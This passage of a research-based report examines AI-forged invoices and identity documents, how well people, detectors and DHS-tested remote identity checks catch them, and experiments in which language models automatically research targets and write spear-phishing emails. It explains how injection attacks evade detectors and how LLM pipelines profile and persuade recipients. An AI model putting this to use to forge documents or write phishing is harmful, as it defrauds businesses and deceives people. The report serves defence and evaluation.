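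The evidence on Bengali is thinner. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tested 12 systems on changing the text in posters, which is closer to what Das and colleagues did. The posters came in 12 languages, and an AI judge scored each result out of 5. Every system did worse outside English. The average was 2.98 in English, 2.68 in Chinese and 2.29 in Bengali, and Hebrew was lowest at 2.13. But the best system, Nano Banana 2, scored 4.10 in English and 4.00 on average in the other eleven languages. It could still be noticeably worse in Bengali, since one language has little effect on an average of eleven.

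Malformed characters are therefore still good evidence that a document is forged, but their absence does little to show that it is genuine. Templates filled in with an ordinary Bengali font never had malformed characters.

### Invoices, payslips, letters and receipts

Most business documents have no hologram or special ink that a digital copy would lack. A genuine invoice or payslip is often a PDF, so a forger can send the same type of file the real company would have sent.

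*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people with lending experience notice such forgeries. The researchers started with 47 genuine documents belonging to the first author, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, but kept the amounts, dates and layout. Three freelancers who had worked in loan processing or underwriting each reviewed one applicant's package. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files.

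The reviewers raised no concern in 115 of their 132 judgements. They identified a flaw the forgery had introduced in only 14 (10.6%), and each of these was a mismatch between two numbers. When they complained about a document's appearance, they cited features that were also in the genuine original.

| Identifying numbers in the file | Judgements | Forgery noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
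| Disagreed only with another file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| No disagreement found | 31 | 0 |

The researchers deliberately left the mismatches in. Their results suggest that reviewers mostly don't compare documents with each other, which software could do. But matching numbers wouldn't prove a package genuine, and an honest applicant's documents can differ because of multiple accounts or a recent change of address.

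The study was very small, with 132 judgements from three people. All the files were forged, so the results can't show how often the reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. Each reviewer was paid $25 or $30 to check more than 40 files in a job advertised as one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes per file. A lender might also contact the employer or the bank before approving a loan. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells software for detecting forged documents, so they have an interest in the result. The result is still striking, because none of the reviewers found an altered field by its appearance.

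Looking for visual flaws also leads people to reject genuine documents. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants judged real receipts and lists to be synthetic 51.3% of the time. They pointed to creases, blurred patches and warped edges, which are to be expected on a receipt that has been in someone's pocket. *Can You Trust What You See?* recommends training people to tell ordinary photographic imperfections from signs of AI.

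In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), six volunteers compared pairs of pages, one from a real customer's document and one from a synthetic document made to test data-extraction software. They identified the real page in 38% of pairs for one set of synthetic documents and 24% for another. They could decline to answer, so rates below 50% don't mean they did worse than guessing. The main faults in the synthetic pages were handwriting that came from a font and missing company logos, which the researchers had left out on purpose but a fraudster could include.

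### Whether business papers matter more than passports

In social engineering against an organisation's staff, ordinary business papers probably matter more than passports. Denise never asked Joan Pell for identification, and would have found it odd if Joan had sent some. She expected invoices, and a letter from the bank was a natural attachment to a change of account. The letter had no security features to check, and Denise had probably never seen a genuine one from that bank. None of these studies counts how often each kind of document appears in real frauds, so the claim that business papers matter more is a judgement about what targets normally ask for.

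A forged document often just removes one reason to hesitate. Joan's helpfulness the week before and the approaching payment date did much to persuade Denise, and she might have paid on the email alone, without the letter.

Forged passports and driving licences matter more at institutions that have to ask for identification. The fraudster behind Joan also needed a bank account, so a single fraud can involve both a forged letter to persuade the victim and a forged passport to obtain the account.

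Forged identity documents can also deceive people directly. In 2025 the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards. In a brief mention of the case, Das and colleagues say the group used the cards in spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular recipient) against people in the defence sector. Such recipients may well know what a real card looks like, so obvious mistakes in the layout or the Korean text could have exposed the forgery. But the cards only had to make a message believable, and someone viewing a card on a screen can't tilt it to check the hologram.

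## How remote identity checks catch or miss a forgery

The fraudster behind Joan Pell needed a bank account to receive Tolworth's money. A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photograph of an identity document and a picture of the customer's face, and software checks both. The software can accept a forger or reject an honest customer, and a bank that tightens the check to stop more forgers generally rejects more honest customers too.

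### From the camera to the decision

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote check into document validation, face recognition and presentation attack detection. Document validation looks for signs of forgery in the picture of the document. Face recognition compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Presentation attack detection, often called a liveness check, tries to establish whether the camera is pointing at a real person or at a photograph, screen or mask. A passive liveness check uses an ordinary picture or video, while an active one asks the user to blink or turn their head. The bank's system then accepts the applicant, refuses them or sends the case to an employee.

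How much each check helps depends on whose face is on the document. Suppose someone applies for an account as Martin Oakes, the invented engineer, with a forged driving licence that shows the applicant's own photograph. The selfie shows a live person who matches the licence, so the applicant correctly passes the liveness check and the face match. Only the document check can stop this application. If the licence shows another real person's portrait instead, the applicant's selfie won't match it, so they need a false face too. Das and colleagues also mention portraits that blend two people's faces, which face recognition may accept for either person.

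### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the forger puts a false document or a false face in front of a genuine camera. An injection attack feeds a prepared image or video into the system in place of the camera's picture. The forger can do this through an ordinary upload form or with software that imitates a camera. Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* reports that, according to the security firm Entrust, imitating a camera is the most common method. Das and colleagues also describe attacks later in the process, in which an intruder changes the detector's score, the stored record or the answer sent back to the bank. These attacks are break-ins that don't depend on the quality of the forged document.

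Printing a document or photographing it on a screen leaves traces that software can search for, even when all the text is plausible. A printer builds colours from tiny dots. When a phone photographs a screen, the screen's pixel grid interferes with the grid of the camera's sensor and produces wavy bands known as moiré.

An injected image may never have been printed or shown on a screen, in which case it has no traces of either. If the forger has changed one line in a photograph of a genuine licence, the rest of the image also has the texture of a real card and the noise of a real camera. A detector that relies on signs of copying will not flag such an image.

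The remaining evidence is in the content of the image. Wrong fonts and contradictory fields are still signs of forgery, and Das and colleagues also list differences in noise between the edited and original areas and blurred edges around a new portrait. These clues are harder to use than moiré because they vary with the type of document and the program used to edit it.

The DeepID Challenge, a 2025 competition, showed how hard it is to detect digital changes to identity documents. Its 26 teams were tested partly on a private set of 20,000 real documents. For comparison, the organisers ran two well-known detectors of edited photographs, which had average error rates of roughly 24–31% on altered text and 37–58% on swapped faces, where guessing would give 50%. Teams that adapted such detectors to identity documents did better, but no team's method could reliably locate one kind of small, well-blended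 change to a text field.

Detectors miss some forgeries partly because training data is scarce. Privacy law restricts the sharing of real identity documents, so researchers mostly train detectors on mock-ups. Of the nine public collections Das and colleagues examined, only one contains anything from real documents, and it consists of small patches from 30 people's cards. Most of the collections cover only printed and on-screen copies, so a detector trained on them has had no examples of injected forgeries.

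Comparing documents across many customers can also help expose forgeries. In one study that the survey describes, software grouped 20,448 Canadian identity documents by visual similarity, which revealed 276 frauds, including 222 that the existing detectors had missed. The frauds were physical forgeries, but the approach should also work on injected images made from the same template.

### Error rates

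The international standard for testing these detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3, gives each mistake its own rate:

APCER = attacks accepted ÷ all attacks

BPCER = genuine items refused ÷ all genuine items

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Most detectors give each picture a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a picture passes. A higher threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

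The EER is convenient for ranking detectors, but a bank has no particular reason to operate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. If it can tolerate missing only one forgery in a hundred, it needs to know how many honest customers the detector will refuse at an APCER of 1%. Two detectors with similar EERs can differ a lot in how many they refuse at that setting.

An EER also depends heavily on the test data. One detector that Das and colleagues describe, trained on Chilean and Mexican identity cards, had an EER of 0.93% on the Chilean cards and 5.99% on the Mexican ones. Their survey also reports EERs of 11.34% and 21.87% from two competitions that tested detectors on unfamiliar data. A low EER on a vendor's own data is therefore weak evidence of how well its product will work on an unfamiliar type of card.

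### Nine detectors and 140 printed cards

Das and colleagues tested nine detectors on unfamiliar cards. They made 140 synthetic identity cards, using AI to replace the text and portraits, and printed them on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices, which gave 560 attack images, and added 136 images of genuine documents taken under matching conditions. Four of the detectors were general-purpose AI models that received only an instruction to judge each image and state their confidence. The other five were image models that researchers had designed or trained to detect forged documents.

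| Detector | APCER, default threshold | BPCER, default threshold | EER | BPCER when APCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% | 26.47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 93.53% | 51.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% | 42.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% | 96.73% |
| DINOv2 | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% | 73.53% |
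| AS-DPAD | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 79.41% | 49.26% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% | 97.06% |
| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% | 91.18% |
| Two-Branch | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 100.00% | 91.18% |

When 1% of forgeries were accepted as genuine (an APCER of 1%), every detector rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. At an APCER of 10%, GPT-5 performed best but still rejected more than a quarter of them.

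At the default threshold, GPT-5 Mini accepted every genuine document, but it also accepted 208 of the 560 forgeries. It tended to err towards acceptance, and tightening the threshold showed how poorly its confidence separated the two groups. Several of the specialised detectors tended to err towards rejection. At the default threshold, EdgeDoc accepted forgeries more often than genuine documents (about 31% versus 24%). It was trained on digital face swaps and text edits, which may explain why it did poorly on printed cards.

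These results are worse than one might expect for printed cards, because printing should have left traces. The test included no injection attacks, which wouldn't leave even those traces.

The table is also not a reliable forecast for a bank. There are only 136 genuine images, and the four photographs of each card aren't independent. Some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of documents (78.24% of 136 is 106.4), presumably because the researchers interpolated between thresholds. None of the nine is a complete commercial identity check. The tests took place in June 2026, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer their makers' newest models, and newer ones may well do better.

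### What the rates mean for 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank and 1% of them are forgers, making 100 forgers and 9,900 honest applicants. If the bank used GPT-5 as its only document check, and the rates from the test held, the results would be as follows.

| | Default threshold | APCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forgers accepted | 37 | 1 |
| Forgers refused | 63 | 99 |
| Honest people accepted | 9,318 | 2,154 |
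| Honest people refused | 582 | 7,746 |

At the default threshold, the bank refuses 645 people, about one in ten of whom is a forger, and it might reasonably send those cases to an employee. At the stricter threshold, it refuses 7,845 people, and only 1.3% of them are forgers. That is hardly more than the 1% among all applicants, so a refusal is almost worthless as evidence of forgery. Acceptance is better evidence that an applicant is genuine, since only about one in 2,150 accepted applicants is a forger, compared with one in 250 at the default.

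The figure of 582 is a rough estimate, based on GPT-5 refusing eight of 136 genuine images. With a sample that small, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, or roughly 300 to 1,100 people.

Sending doubtful cases to an employee helps only if the employee has better evidence than the same picture. The lending reviewers in Ren and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed altered documents. An employee who can ask for a second document or contact the issuer has a much better chance of catching a forgery. Das and colleagues also argue that people should be able to appeal, because a wrong refusal can shut someone out of a service they need, and an error rate doesn't explain any individual decision.

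### The US government's tests of commercial systems

Commercial systems do better, but how much better varies greatly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested them in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) and again in 2025 in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). It published the results without naming the vendors, but some have since identified themselves.

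The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 12 document checks on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake American state identity cards in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, performance depended on which state's card was checked and which phone photographed it. DHS kept the detailed results private.

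It was more open about RIVR, which tested seven document checks on cards from Maryland and California. The forgeries came through a partnership with a DHS forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system, number 6, met the minimum standards for both the rate of accepting forgeries and the rate of refusing genuine documents. System 5 refused 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. System 4 refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

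Microblink has identified itself as the only vendor to meet every threshold, with 0.88% of forgeries accepted and 3.15% of genuine documents refused. Among the 10,000 applicants, those rates would let about one forger through and turn away some 312 honest people. GPT-5 had to turn away 7,746 to do equally well against forgers. The two tests used different forgeries, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the task is much more feasible than the results for publicly available models alone would imply. A shop might prefer System 5, though a bank probably shouldn't, because it would turn away only 59 honest people but let through about 14 forgers.

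The other parts of the check have done better. In RIVR, 10 of 16 face-matching systems met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some of the weaker systems had trouble with the earlier step of cropping the portrait from the document. In the earlier RIVTD tests, impostors who were demographically similar to their victims succeeded ten times as often as random impostors.

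Results for liveness checks ranged widely. In RIVTD, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but another let through 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout. Active systems wrongly refused 20% of users aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of younger adults. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of the 18 liveness systems in RIVR let through no attacks (an APCER of 0%).

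Arun Vemury, who advises DHS on biometrics, attributes the difference between face matching and document and liveness checks to independent testing. The US government has tested face recognition independently for decades and told developers where it failed, while the other two have had little of this, according to HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*. He expects similar testing to bring them similar progress, which seems plausible, although forgers improve too.

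A good component doesn't guarantee a good complete check, because an honest person has to pass every part. If document validation, the liveness check and face recognition each accepted 90% of honest users, and their mistakes were independent, the full check would accept

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73,

or 73%. DHS combined the components it had tested in 3,024 ways. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC is a contractor that sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion that buyers should test before they buy. The median also covers pairings that no sensible buyer would choose. SAIC cites another US government study in which five tested systems accepted a median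 of 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups.

Security doesn't multiply with each added check. A forger who puts their own photo on someone else's licence passes both the face match and the liveness check because the face is theirs and they are really in front of the camera, so adding better versions of either check won't stop them.

Ordinary conditions also affect remote identity checks. Howard and colleagues at SAIC and DHS photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the photos through nine commercial passive liveness checks. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a system as successful if it refused less than 3% of them on each phone.

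| Conditions | Systems that refused less than 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Good lighting, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Very low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One system refused no volunteers in office light but, on one of the phones, refused 66% of them in low light. In a statistical model of all nine systems, a typical system would refuse an estimated 1.4% of genuine users in an office, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in the dark. The software may therefore flag someone applying from a dim bedroom as an attacker. The experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the systems that refused more volunteers would also have caught more forgers.

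RIVR's document test uses genuine and counterfeit cards and smartphone images, as described in *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026). A bank can therefore learn more from the published rates about counterfeit cards than about injected images. In September 2026 DHS expanded the programme to explicitly target AI-generated documents and deepfakes, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026).

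### What the standards ask for

The RIVTD results led DHS to recommend document checks with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update reports that NIST built this recommendation into SP 800-63-4, the current edition of its digital identity guidelines. A system that only just met this modest limit for both kinds of error would let through nearly 10 of the 100 forgers and turn away almost 990 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Yet most of the systems in RIVR's document test would not meet it, judging by how many missed the programme's own minimum standards.

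SP 800-63-4 also calls for controls against injected and forged media, but methods for testing these controls are less settled. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, and CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, sets out how to evaluate defences against injected biometric data, such as a prepared video of a face. A system could do well under both and still accept an injected picture of a passport. Das and colleagues found no common evaluation method that covers both presentation and injection attacks on documents, which makes vendors' figures hard to compare.

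The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, counts both fabricated documents and altered versions of existing ones as inauthentic, whether physical or digital (*Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*, 2026). A buyer should still ask which of these a particular certificate covers, and whether the test submitted any of them directly, bypassing the camera.

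### Signed chips and digital licences

All of the document checks described so far judge whether a picture looks genuine. A signed chip allows a different kind of check. When a government issues a passport with a chip, it computes a digital signature from the data on the chip, including the holder's name and portrait, using a secret key. Anyone can check the result with a matching public key:

Verify(public key, data, signature) → valid or invalid

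Changing one letter of the name stored on the chip invalidates its signature, as with Aadhaar's signed QR code. A forger needs the issuer's secret key to produce a new signature, and an image generator can't supply that key, however realistic its pictures. The check has no threshold to tune, so the bank doesn't have to refuse honest people to catch invented documents. Poor lighting doesn't affect the check, but a damaged chip may be unreadable.

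A signature alone doesn't prevent copying, because somebody who photographs an Aadhaar code copies the signature too. Many chips therefore also hold their own secret key, which never leaves the chip. The reader sends a fresh random number, and only a chip with that key can respond correctly, so a copy of the data without the key fails.

The signed portrait also addresses the weakness in checks that Martin's forged licence exploited, which was that the forger could choose the photograph. A forger can't choose the photograph in a chip that the government has signed, so the face match compares the selfie with a picture the applicant didn't supply.

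A mobile driving licence, which an American state issues to the holder's phone, applies the same idea without a card. US regulators have said that banks and credit unions may use these licences to verify customers (Kimery, 2026, *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*). Login.gov, the sign-in service that many federal agencies share, has also added them (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*). NIST, Congress and the Treasury are involved in the wider move towards cryptographic identity, which Kimery attributes to mass data breaches as well as AI fraud (2026, *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*). Breaches matter because a check that asks for personal details is of little use once criminals can buy those details.

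Signed credentials still depend on enrolment, the step at which the issuer decides who somebody is. If a forger persuades an office to issue a real licence in Martin's name, its signature will be valid and every bank that checks it will accept Martin. Das and colleagues consider failures at issuance rare but potentially systemic. Remote enrolment would be a particular worry, because a state that set up digital licences from a photograph of a card and a selfie would face the same forgeries as the bank, and one mistake there would be far more useful to the forger.

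A valid signature also doesn't prove that the person presenting the credential is its owner. Someone may have stolen the phone or passport, or the owner may have lent it for money. Das and colleagues also warn of relay attacks, in which a genuine chip somewhere else responds to the reader's requests. The bank therefore still needs the face match and the liveness check, and the signature doesn't stop an attacker from trying to inject a false video of the owner's face.

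Some people have no signed credential because they lack a passport or a suitable phone, or live in a state that doesn't issue mobile licences. Das and colleagues add that many remote checks can't read a chip. A bank that requires a signed credential excludes these customers, but if it accepts photographs instead, forgers can submit them too.

Suppose that 70% of the 9,900 honest applicants use a chip and the bank keeps the photograph route for everyone else. The 100 forgers will all choose photographs, alongside 2,970 honest people. With GPT-5 at its default threshold, the bank now wrongly refuses about 175 people instead of 582, but the same 37 forgers get in. A more thorough check becomes more practical, because the bank has only 3,070 photographs to examine instead of 10,000, and about one in 31 comes from a forger. The extra scrutiny would fall on people who lack a passport or a recent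 phone, and some of them will also have the most trouble producing a second document.

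## Personalised phishing messages

A bank's identity checks don't protect someone like Denise, who had only Joan Pell's emails to judge. Those emails were phishing messages, which try to trick people into opening a link, revealing a password or paying money. Most phishing sends the same text to thousands of people. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its recipient, used to require someone to research each person and write to them by hand, but a language model can now do that work for a few cents.

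In two experiments, researchers sent AI-written spear phishing messages to real inboxes and measured the click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opened. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a click rate of 54%. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10%.

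### From public facts to a message

A tailored message starts with public information about the recipient, such as a staff page, a conference programme or social media posts. A program collects this material, and a language model condenses the information about the recipient into a short profile. The model then uses the profile to choose a plausible sender and a reason for writing. If a staff page showed that the recipient handles supplier payments, the message might invite them to a seminar on invoicing software.

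Some errors occur because two people share a name. Suppose a search for Denise Marlow also finds a marathon runner of that name in Leeds. If the model merges the two, the phishing message congratulates Denise on a race she didn't run. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases and found little useful information in another 8%, although the volunteers had stated their field and university. Czybik and colleagues started from email addresses alone, and their models sometimes combined details of two people with similar names.

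Models also invent details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had several models write emails based on the Instagram posts of 200 people. On average, a person's posts named eight or nine entities, such as people, places and organisations. The emails named between 17 and 50, most of them made up, and used only one or two real facts about the recipient. An invented detail is a mistake when the recipient knows the truth, but some invention is necessary, since a fictional seminar needs a venue and an organiser.

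Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested how much each kind of detail helps a phishing message. They asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight messages for each person, using four different amounts of this information. The participants, who knew the messages were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

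| Information the model had | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The colleague's name may account for most of the last increase. At the most detailed level, 300 of the 358 messages had a named sender who mentioned the real colleague, and participants said they would open the link in 47% of these. The published percentages imply a rate of 21% for the other 58. However, GPT-4o determined which messages mentioned the colleague, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

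Wrong personal details weakened the messages. When participants explained their ratings, about a third of their comments on personal details were negative. One person who received a message about lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Correct details could also fail if the message came through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because the participant expected a phone call or a Teams message instead.

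Personal detail also made people less likely to say they would report the message. Among those who wouldn't open the link, the share fell from 37% at the least detailed level to 28% at the most detailed. These are stated intentions in a survey, but a similar decline in practice would matter because security teams often learn of attacks from such reports.

*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, describes a system that starts from an email address and has to infer the recipient's name. Personalised emails drew more clicks than a generic one, and getting the name right was essential to their credibility. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two groups were recruited differently. Students from cybersecurity and machine-learning courses who had signed up through a form received the personalised emails, while the university's IT department supplied the other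 group.

### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, for a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

The control group received a lightly edited scam email about a research workshop. The second group received an email the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion. For the third group, GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same AI system, but the researchers could correct them before sending them.

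The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate the number of clicks in each group.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

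The intervals are wide because the groups are small. For a click rate p in a group of n people, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.10,

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 20 percentage points either way. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small groups.

The AI emails clearly beat the ordinary scam email, by 42 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a gap of about 20 to 65 points. It is much less certain that AI matched the experts. Their rates were almost identical, but the true difference could be as large as 28 points in either direction.

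The comparison with experts has other problems. Everyone in the expert group got the same text, an offer to join a cross-disciplinary research project, with only the name changed. The experiment therefore doesn't compare AI with an expert who studies each target, and it can't support the claim that AI has caught up with one. A formatting error also turned the last 25 words into one long link in 11 of the 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended, though the difference could easily be chance.

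About half the recipients of the expert email clicked, although it contained almost nothing about them as individuals. It offered research work, which is attractive to people at universities, so choosing the right subject for a group may achieve much of what researching each person does. Recipients did notice the individual research, however, and about 40% of the survey answers in both AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

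### An experiment with 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test at TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, as part of its regular phishing training. The university insisted on a warning, so a week before the first phishing email, all staff received a briefing with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. By agreement, the spam filter let the researchers' emails through.

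The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees and sent 3,310 of them an AI-written personalised email. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, read the top five search results for each address, created a profile, picked one of 12 invented senders and wrote the email. Most emails were about conferences, seminars or possible collaborations. For another 100 randomly chosen employees, a researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes on research and two on writing.

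Everyone else received one of two generic emails. One, written by a person, asked staff to change a password. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited them to a survey about internal communication.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
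| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The published rate for AI-personalised emails is 10.0%, because the researchers divided by the 3,310 emails sent. They divided by emails delivered for the other three groups, and the same method would give 10.4% for the AI-personalised emails.

The researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. They had only 99 recipients, so their true rate could be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. This is a better comparison of human and machine than Heiding and colleagues' because the researcher tailored every message and worked from the same kind of public information as the AI.

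### Whether personalisation triples the clicks

According to Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. Their exact ratio is 2.74, but that includes the researcher's 100 emails among the personalised ones. Without those 100 emails, the ratio is 2.6.

A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had a public profile, because the models needed one to personalise the message. But 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees without a public profile, who clicked on only 3.6% of them. Employees with a profile clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails they received. Some of the addresses without a profile may belong to people who rarely read their email.

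The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who had profiles, 200 at each of three levels of public information. The results, given in their appendix, allow a fair comparison.

| Public information | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
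| A lot | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All three | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |

Among comparable people, the personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones (10.4% against 5.9%), with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Against the AI-written generic email alone, the ratio is 1.5, with an interval of just under 1 to 2.4. The control groups are so small that one extra click changes a rate by about one percentage point. Personalisation very probably increased clicks, but "nearly doubles" describes the effect better than "almost triples".

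Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the generic emails were about a password and a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about academic events. The success of Heiding and colleagues' shared research offer suggests that a generic conference invitation might have done better than either generic email.

Employees with the most public information were the hardest to fool, and personalisation hardly helped with them. Czybik and colleagues think their models paraphrased long profiles too freely and drifted from the facts. The drift they measured was slight, however. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate. Professors and others with long public records may get so many conference invitations that they ignore them. The researchers couldn't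 check this because they had no data on who their recipients were.

In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, people with little public information clicked twice as often as those with a lot. This complicates the usual advice to put less about oneself online, although the researchers also recommend removing unnecessary personal details. Having no public information at all does prevent this kind of personalisation, but few people who deal with outsiders at work can manage that.

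### Why the click rates differ so much

The gap between 54% and 10% is too large to be due to chance, since even the low end of Heiding and colleagues' interval is 35%. Differences between the recipients probably account for a good part of it. The volunteers had signed up for emails and were expecting them, whereas the employees had just read a warning and an instruction to delete suspicious messages. 12% of the volunteers clicked on even the ordinary scam email, twice the 5.9% rate for generic emails among Braunschweig employees with public profiles. The 12% represents only three people, so the comparison is rough.

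The volunteers had also provided their field and university, which helped the tool find the right person. The emails often offered research opportunities, which some recipients were already looking for, including one who wrote that they were applying for similar programmes. An employee with a permanent job has less reason to be interested in such offers.

The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used two of the best commercial models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which were small for the time. In a small trial with consenting people, Czybik's team found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their own models, but they didn't measure how many more clicks the better profiles would have produced.

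The Braunschweig figure is the better starting point for an organisation estimating its own risk, because the recipients were ordinary staff at work who hadn't volunteered. It probably underestimates the risk in a workplace where nobody has just been warned.

Neither experiment used a model from 2026, and even Francia and colleagues' survey, published in September 2026, used GPT-4o. Newer models should confuse namesakes less often and write better messages. By their own ratings, 71% of Heiding and colleagues' AI emails needed no changes in 2024, up from 25% in 2023, although the 2023 figures may rest on very few emails. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, which seems too confident because the researcher had only seven minutes per person and a model can read far more in that time. The share of people who open the email will still limit the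 click rate.

### What a click costs

The researcher at Braunschweig spent seven minutes on each message, and 24.2% of recipients clicked, so each click took

7 minutes ÷ 0.242 ≈ 29 minutes

of skilled work. The AI messages cost about 3 cents each and one in ten produced a click, which makes about 30 cents per click. Heiding and colleagues' own cost estimates use hourly wages of $2.25, a world average, and $34.55, the US average. At those wages, 29 minutes of work costs about $1.10 or $17.

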